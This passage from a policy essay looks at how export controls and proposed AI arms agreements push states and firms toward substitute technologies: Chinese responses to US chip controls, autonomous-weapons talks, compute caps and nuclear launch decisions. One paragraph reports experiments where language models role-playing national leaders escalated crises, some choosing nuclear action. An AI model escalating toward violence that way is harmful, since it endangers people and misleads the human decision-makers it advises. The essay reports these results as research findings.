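Sales after the United States relaxed its policy also suggest that American limits were not the main reason for Turkish sales. In 2020 the United States loosened its treatment of drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour, including the Reaper. Turkish sales should have slowed if those limits had been their main cause, but they grew much faster after Azerbaijan used TB2s to win back territory from Armenia that autumn. This test is imperfect because Washington still decided each sale individually. It relaxed the rules again in September 2025, partly to compete with China and Turkey (Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules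 to Fast Track Drone Sales*), and it is too early to tell whether buyers will switch back to American drones.

The regime may also have influenced how drones are designed. The research institute RAND counted ten countries with drones in the strictest category and more than 15 with drones just below its thresholds, according to SDQuebec. Navies similarly built cruisers to the 10,000-ton limit, though many drone buyers may have chosen smaller models for their price. General Atomics developed the Predator XP, an unarmed version of an older drone, specifically for export (Teal Group's *Export Controls Threaten U.S. Edge in Foreign UAV Markets*).

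### Fewer chips, or Chinese ones

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded by designing slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and sold them in China until the US government tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the policy for the H200, a fairly powerful Nvidia chip, by reviewing sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)).

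Some Chinese AI companies have responded by getting more out of each chip. DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with models that rivalled American ones. It had trained the underlying model in about two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's weakened chips. In November 2026 another company, Z.AI, released a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

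Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to constraints on the industry and partly to government policy. Export controls probably made efficiency more urgent, but every AI company wants to spend less on computing, so some of this research would have happened anyway. American companies can also copy published methods and apply them to far more chips.

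Some of the apparent efficiency relied on distilling American models, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing this, and The Business Times reports that their safeguards are one reason Z.AI is behind schedule with its next flagship model.

Another response has been to buy Chinese chips, mainly from Huawei. This is the closest parallel to Australia's receiver, though on a much larger scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia is expected to make about 5.9 million, and each is much more powerful on average. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total computing power would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

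Huawei was selling AI chips before the 2022 controls, and China's government had wanted a domestic chip industry for much longer, so the controls didn't start this investment, but they did give Huawei customers. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because Huawei's software is less reliable. China's government seems less willing than Australia's to drop the substitute when access returns. After Washington allowed sales of some Nvidia chips to resume in 2025, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying them.

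The substitute has also depended on foreign parts. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC despite the controls, The Decoder reports. The current bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

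The United States restricts exports of both advanced chips and the machines that make them. As in Ferguson's example of a double ban, it has limited the substitute along with the original. It could do so because it and its allies control much of the supply, whereas treaty negotiators would have to persuade the other side to accept the second limit.

### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, a requirement that BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. But a Malaysian data centre, for example, could own the chips and sell computing time to a Chinese customer. In October 2026 ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that this rented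 computing was equivalent to about 1 million H100s for the year and was forecast to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, largely closes this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, at one site or across several linked ones. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule should stop Chinese companies from doing this abroad without a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

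Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. In July it was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its next large model (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). The expected delay suggests that better methods and Huawei chips can't fully replace the chips Moonshot rents.

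The rule concerns who uses the computing, not whose model runs on it. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. Many of these models are free to download, so a company outside China can still run one on American chips for its own customers.

Smuggling is harder to measure. In November 2026 Fortune reported on a $2.5 billion smuggling scandal. At roughly $40,000 each, that would buy at most 62,500 of Nvidia's best current chips, equivalent to about 160,000 H100s. The Information has reported over $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China through one set of business ties, though some of those sales may have been legal. Sellers had a strong motive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes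 the Chinese market as "massively lucrative" for Nvidia.

Renting and smuggling are ways to get the denied American chips rather than replace them, so they have more in common with evading a treaty than with displacement.

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | Did it rely on goods the United States restricts? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, worldwide output in 2026 | 23 million | Not applicable |
| Huawei, output in 2026 | 880,000 | Partly, for dies and memory |
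| Chips Chinese companies rented abroad, 2026 | About 1 million | Yes |
| $2.5 billion of smuggled hardware | At most 160,000 | Yes |

The first two rows show a year's production and the third shows capacity in use, so they can't simply be added together. But Chinese companies seem to have had about as much computing power from rented American chips as Huawei produced in a year.

### Civilian models and military uses

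Nearly all of this evidence concerns civilian companies. Moonshot and Z.AI sell AI models to the public and to businesses, and their spending on chips isn't military investment. The controls have a military purpose, and one American rule, which FR Tracker reproduces, lists uses of AI such as electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. But a chip shortage that slows a company's work on its next chatbot may not slow these military uses.

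A military also needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry. China's military spent an estimated $1.6 billion on AI systems in 2020. Epoch AI assumes that one of Huawei's new chips costs about $20,000, so that sum would buy about 80,000 of them, or about 5 per cent of Huawei's output in 2026. The military surely spends more now, and much of its budget goes on things other than chips. Even so, if the Chinese government gave the armed forces first choice, they could probably get most of the chips they needed while civilian companies went short. Export controls are even less likely to hold back the software that guides a small drone to its target, because it runs on cheap onboard processors.

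Computer hacking is the military skill that public tests measure best. In October 2026, the leading downloadable model on Epoch AI's combined measure of cyber ability was Chinese, and it was six to seven months behind the best American models (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). This is close to the gap in general ability, but it is weak evidence of how well armed forces use AI. There is no public evidence that the chip controls have changed how much China's military spends on AI, or moved its money to other weapons.

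### How far the substitutes fall short

The Gulf states replaced American drones quickly because another country was already making something similar. Australia spent over a decade working on its own receiver and then bought the American one for its fighters. China has put far more money and talent into its substitute than Australia could, but it is still a long way from replacing what it lost.

Epoch AI's figure of 4 per cent understates how much Huawei has replaced, because it compares Huawei's output with all of Nvidia's, and China would have bought only part of that. Before the controls, China accounted for roughly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's 880,000 is about 19 per cent of that. Huawei would have sold some chips even without the controls, so the extra production the controls caused replaces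 less than a fifth of the chips China probably lost.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, both in chip performance and in the total computing power it produces. China also trails the United States in the size of individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site.

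The gap in models is much smaller. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The gap narrowed sharply in 2025, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. Recent estimates put it at six to nine months (Freedom Frequency's *America and China*), and Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine.

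Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, a smaller lag than the difference in computing would suggest. Freedom Frequency reports that the United States has about seven times as much computing as China. If developers used four times as much computing each year and nothing else mattered, a country with a seventh of the computing would be about 17 months behind. Better methods probably explain some of the difference, but so do distillation and rented American chips, both of which American companies and the US government are now restricting. If the new rule holds and the gap stays at around seven months through 2027, that will be good evidence that Chinese developers have found real substitutes. If the gap widens towards 17 months, they were relying mainly on American technology.

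## How AI arms agreements could limit displacement

No treaty in force specifically limits military AI, so negotiators can still choose what to leave unregulated. The main proposals are rules on autonomous weapons, a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and a cap on training compute.

### The current proposals

The talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), have made the most progress. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as incendiary weapons and landmines. In early September 2026, its members agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components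 operating together" that can find, choose and kill a target without an operator intervening. The definition appears to exclude decision-support systems where a person decides each attack.

In October a Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, proposed finishing a draft treaty by 2028. Seven other countries wanted one in 2027, and 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, and the United States and Russia objected. On 21 November its members gave their expert group two years to draft rules but did not decide whether the rules will be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating binding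 rules immediately.

The only commitments on AI in nuclear weapons are political statements. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar statement in November 2024. Meanwhile, AI is moving closer to those decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to link sensors and commanders across the armed services, with AI sorting and analysing the information. The strategy includes connecting the nuclear command system to this network.

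Caps on training compute are still only researchers' proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) suggested banning AI systems above an agreed limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a far more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models that exceed the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because AI could otherwise keep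 improving without more computing.

### Five design choices

Some treaties ban a purpose, as the chemical weapons ban does through its general-purpose criterion. Similarly, a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently. It doesn't ban lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which American troops later used at checkpoints in Iraq. Dazzlers are a much milder substitute, so this gap did little harm.

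A gap in an AI treaty could matter more. The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), would let states keep a few otherwise unlawful autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. A laboratory that builds these weapons to develop countermeasures would also learn how to build them for attack.

The main problem with a purpose ban is that inspectors have to establish intent. Scher and colleagues reduce this difficulty by presuming intent. Their draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors need to prove only that the limits were broken. A weapons treaty could likewise presume that an army intends to use any autonomous mode it installs. This presumption would have settled the argument over the override switch in Spider,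 the American substitute for landmines.

**Covering future technologies.** The negotiators of the ABM Treaty knew that lasers or some other invention might replace the interceptors, launchers and radars it limited. They added Agreed Statement D, under which the two governments would discuss specific limits if either side created defences "based on other physical principles" that could do the same job. Neither could deploy such a system until they agreed.

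In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted space-based defences, announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test these new systems anywhere, though not to deploy them. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected this reading. Congress refused to pay for tests that depended on it, and President Clinton abandoned it in 1993. Neither side deployed a laser defence while the treaty lasted, but the lasers weren't ready for deployment anyway.

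New START had a weaker clause than the ABM Treaty, which kept a new weapon out of service while governments disagreed about it. Under New START, a side that believed a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging could raise the question in a joint commission, but the weapon stayed legal and the other side could go on building it in the meantime. Both countries tried to exempt weapons they might want. The US Senate declared in 2010 that long-range conventional weapons wouldn't count as a new kind, and Russia later denied that the clause applied to its Poseidon torpedo and Burevestnik cruise missile.

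In an AI treaty, such a clause can cover a great deal of harmless software. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly because a treaty limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to invent something else. They admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. The clause is likely to fail the way both nuclear clauses did, through a dispute over what the words cover that starts once someone has a programme to protect.

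A treaty can also start narrow and widen later through scheduled reviews. The Washington naval treaty called for a conference after eight years to consider new technical developments. The powers met sooner, in London in 1930, and extended the limits to smaller ships.

The best precedent is an environmental treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Finke (2026) surveys it, among other agreements, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how a limit on AI might end. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with HCFCs, which do less damage to the ozone layer, and partly with HFCs, which spare it but strongly warm the climate. Governments added limits on HCFCs in 1992 and HFCs in 2016. A two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, but adding a new one takes an amendment that each country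 has to ratify. It helped that a few companies made most of these chemicals and had new replacements to sell.

An AI treaty would need to be updated faster than the CCW, which holds review conferences about every five years and lets any member block a change. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of a technical body could lower the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore withhold approval to protect a substitute technology in which it was ahead. A review can also weaken a treaty. The GGE on LAWS draft, for example, allows its definition to be changed later, including to exclude some types of weapon.

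Fast reviews also have a drawback for members, who don't know what they'll have to give up. Finke therefore expects states to want a way out, and recommends letting them withdraw at four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre. Finke also warns that if a limit has a fixed end date, developers may spend the last months preparing to expand and lobbying against renewal.

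A ceiling on military spending could limit how much of the money freed by a treaty goes into other weapons. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent and give part of the savings to poorer countries. The General Assembly approved the idea, but the countries never made the cuts. Western governments said that they couldn't compare budgets or trust the Soviet figures. Their distrust was justified, since in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev revealed a defence budget of 77 billion roubles, nearly four times the official number. The UN's work did produce a standard form in 1980 that countries can use to report their spending voluntarily.

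In the two-weapon example, the treaty capped a at 20 and the military kept its budget of 100, so b rose from 50 to 80. A ceiling of 100 on total spending would not have changed that, but a ceiling of 70 would have kept b at 50. Negotiators therefore have to set the ceiling below the existing budget by as much as the treaty saves, which a military that hopes to keep the money will resist.

Even a trustworthy spending ceiling would do little about AI. Civilian companies pay for most of the research, and software can cheaply change what a weapon does. If a guidance module costs $100, an army could equip a million drones for $100 million. That is less than 1 per cent of what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026.

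**Exchanging information.** Governments can tell each other about weapons they haven't agreed to limit. Under the Vienna Document, which dates from 1990, members of a European security organisation that includes the United States and Russia exchange data every year on troops, major weapons and budgets. A country that deploys a new type of major weapon also has to demonstrate it to the others. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for limits on military AI, and see such measures as a more realistic start.

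In the formal model, two rivals under the same cap could settle on high or low spending, depending on what each expected the other to buy. Reliable information about b could help them settle on low spending. For AI, a useful exchange might cover how many weapons can attack without human approval, what they can attack, and how many AI chips each military runs. The GGE on LAWS draft proposes a much narrower, voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews.

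Rivals that exchange reports learn from them, which could spread the weapons the reports cover. The exchange is also likely to fail when states need it most. For example, Russia stopped supplying its yearly data under the Vienna Document after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Three agreements checked

The table applies the same questions to three sample agreements. "Danger" compares the substitute with the activity that the agreement limits.

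| | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Cap on training compute | Ban on AI in launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose left unmet | Hitting soldiers despite jamming, with few operators | Having a better general model than a rival | Being able to retaliate after a surprise attack |
| Nearest substitutes | Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons against vehicles | Better algorithms, more computing at the time of use | AI warning and advice, launch authority for lower commanders |
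| Danger | Less if operators have time to judge | Greater for algorithms, less for computing at the time of use | Less, unless leaders simply follow the AI |
| Visible to inspectors? | Hardly | Chips yes, algorithms hardly | No |
| Clause to cover them | A human judges each attack on a person, and other targets must be purely military | A cap that falls each year, limits on research and on large groups of chips | Confirmation of an attack without AI, no delegation |

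Under the ban on targeting people, a decision-support system would meet most of the military need, since a drone could still finish an approved attack by itself if jamming cut its radio link. Whether such a system is safer depends on how carefully the operator checks its targets. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each person marked by a system called Lavender. Israel's army said its analysts had to examine targets independently.

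Requiring approval doesn't limit the number of attacks much either, so the benefit would have to come from better decisions. If 500 operators took two minutes over each target, they could approve 15,000 an hour, more targets than most armies would have.

Weapons that attack vehicles without human approval are a more worrying substitute. A ban on targeting people would leave them legal, just as the Ottawa Convention left anti-vehicle mines legal, even though attacks on vehicles can kill the people inside. A sensor can recognise a tank fairly easily, but may not be able to tell an army truck from a civilian one. The covering clause could restrict such weapons to objects that only armed forces use, such as tanks and radars. To keep weapons under control, the GGE on LAWS draft advises states to limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, but this advice would not ban any type of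 weapon.

Inspectors would have trouble checking any of this. Fujimoto and Benz point out that INF Treaty inspectors could measure neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No one has a comparable test for what an AI system will do. A treaty could instead require armies to record who approved each attack on a person and how long the approval took. An army could forge these records, but investigators could at least compare them with other evidence after a disputed attack.

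The September definition helps here because it depends on what a weapon can do. On a natural reading, it covers a drone with an autonomous mode even if the owner promises to leave that mode off. It is less useful against a drone that could gain the mode through a software update on the day a war began.

A military under the cap on training compute would still want a better model than its rival's for planning, intelligence and hacking. It could keep using existing models, and the cap would hardly affect its ability to build small drones, because their guidance software takes very little compute to train.

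Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years would produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, governments would have to cut the cap threefold every year. In just over four years, the cap would reach 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring.

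Secret training would also get easier. The draft leaves groups of chips unmonitored up to the equivalent of 16 H100s. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. After four years of threefold annual improvement in training methods, they could train an equally capable model in 18 days. Baker (2023) also says that a compute threshold should change as methods improve, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

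Most of that progress would not be displacement, because companies want cheaper training whether or not a treaty exists. If the cap led them to work harder on algorithms, and the yearly improvement rose from threefold to fourfold, efficiency would improve 256-fold over four years instead of 81-fold, and the treaty would account for only the difference. Some speed-up is plausible, given how some Chinese companies responded to chip controls. But researchers often test new methods in large experiments, so a strict cap could also slow their work. In that case, computing and research would be complements, and displacement would be negative.

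Better algorithms are a more dangerous substitute than extra computing at the time of use, because they spread easily and make powerful models affordable for more countries and groups. They can also arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Extra computing at the time of use requires large numbers of chips, which inspectors can find and governments can switch off. Inspectors would still have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Under the draft, they would be stationed at the data centres until engineers develop a reliable way to check remotely.

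The restriction on research into better algorithms is the most intrusive part of the draft. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved methods, and governments would look for banned research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. The plan looks weaker if AI systems can do much of the research themselves, since inspectors can't learn much by interviewing people who took little part in it. The draft is meant to stop AI development before that point, so an early start is important.

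**The ban on AI in launch decisions.** Leaders have perhaps half an hour to respond to intercontinental missiles, and less if a submarine fires from nearby. They worry that an attack could kill them or cut their communications before they can order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision.

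If a treaty kept AI out of the decision, governments could still use it to interpret warnings and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide and only an AI-written summary to rely on would have limited control. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played the leaders of countries in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models. The experiments used chatbots playing a role rather than military systems, but the results are a reason to keep some of the evidence leaders see free of AI.

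In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because ground radar had detected nothing. The incident suggests that the clause should require evidence from a second source that doesn't pass through the same software before anyone presents an attack as confirmed. The treaty could also bar leaders from giving launch authority to lower commanders. Delegating that authority would keep humans in control but multiply the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

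No nuclear power would let foreign inspectors examine its command system, so this agreement would depend on promises. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971. Without inspections, they promised to maintain safeguards against accidental launch and to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. Unverified promises are more credible here than in most arms control because each side has its own reasons not to launch by mistake. Some displacement would even be welcome, because if governments spent more on submarines and command posts that could survive an attack, leaders would feel less need to decide within minutes.

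### Broad limits or tolerable gaps

The main objection to closing these gaps is that a broader treaty is harder to define, verify and accept. The new definition of autonomous weapons already shows how hard it is to set the scope. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. EJIL: Talk! describes a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The old wording excluded the station because the battery can fire without the data. The new wording, "operating together", might cover any sensor that can contribute to an attack, so states might have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that isn't a weapon. The chair of the talks said that the two versions meant the same thing. The broader reading would leave armies fewer ways around the rules, but could give a reluctant government a reason to reject them.

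Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, that software needs less physical infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and that the technology may change during negotiations. Broader agreements also attract fewer signatories. Lippert and Becker found that stronger states sometimes accepted limits in Europe because the agreements did not restrict other parts of their forces. In the CCW, one determined objector can block a treaty.

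AI agreements could begin with weak rules that governments tighten over time. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. International inspectors covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. The early systems had serious gaps, and Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite inspections. That failure persuaded governments to strengthen the systems. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI chips, with legal powers that let governments close its gaps quickly when they have the political will. Scher and colleagues also propose stages, starting with transparency.

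A broader treaty can sometimes be easier to accept. A government may refuse to give up autonomous drones if it expects its rival to get the same advantage from decision-support software, but it may agree if the treaty also regulates that software.

Another reply is to accept that a treaty will leave some technologies unregulated. Hedley Bull argued that negotiators always have to leave something out, and some past substitutes, such as underground nuclear tests and the cruisers of the 1920s, have been tolerable. On this view, a narrow treaty is better than none if the substitutes do less harm than the weapons it stops. The ban on targeting people could meet this condition if operators really judged each target, and so could the ban on AI in launch decisions. A compute cap without any limits on research is less likely to meet it.

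The hardest case is a narrow treaty that makes a broader one less likely, as the cruise missile made SALT II harder to conclude. Suppose a broad treaty would prevent 9 units of harm and has a 30 per cent chance of success, so waiting for it would prevent an expected 2.7 units. A narrow treaty available now would prevent 10 units, but its substitute would cause 8, leaving a net reduction of 2. If signing it didn't change the chance of the broad treaty, which would prevent the remaining 7 units, the expected reduction would be 2 plus 30 per cent of 7, or 4.1. Signing would be worse than waiting only if it cut that chance below 10 per cent. If the substitute caused only 4 units of harm, the narrow treaty would prevent a net 6 and be worth signing even if it permanently ruled out the broad one.
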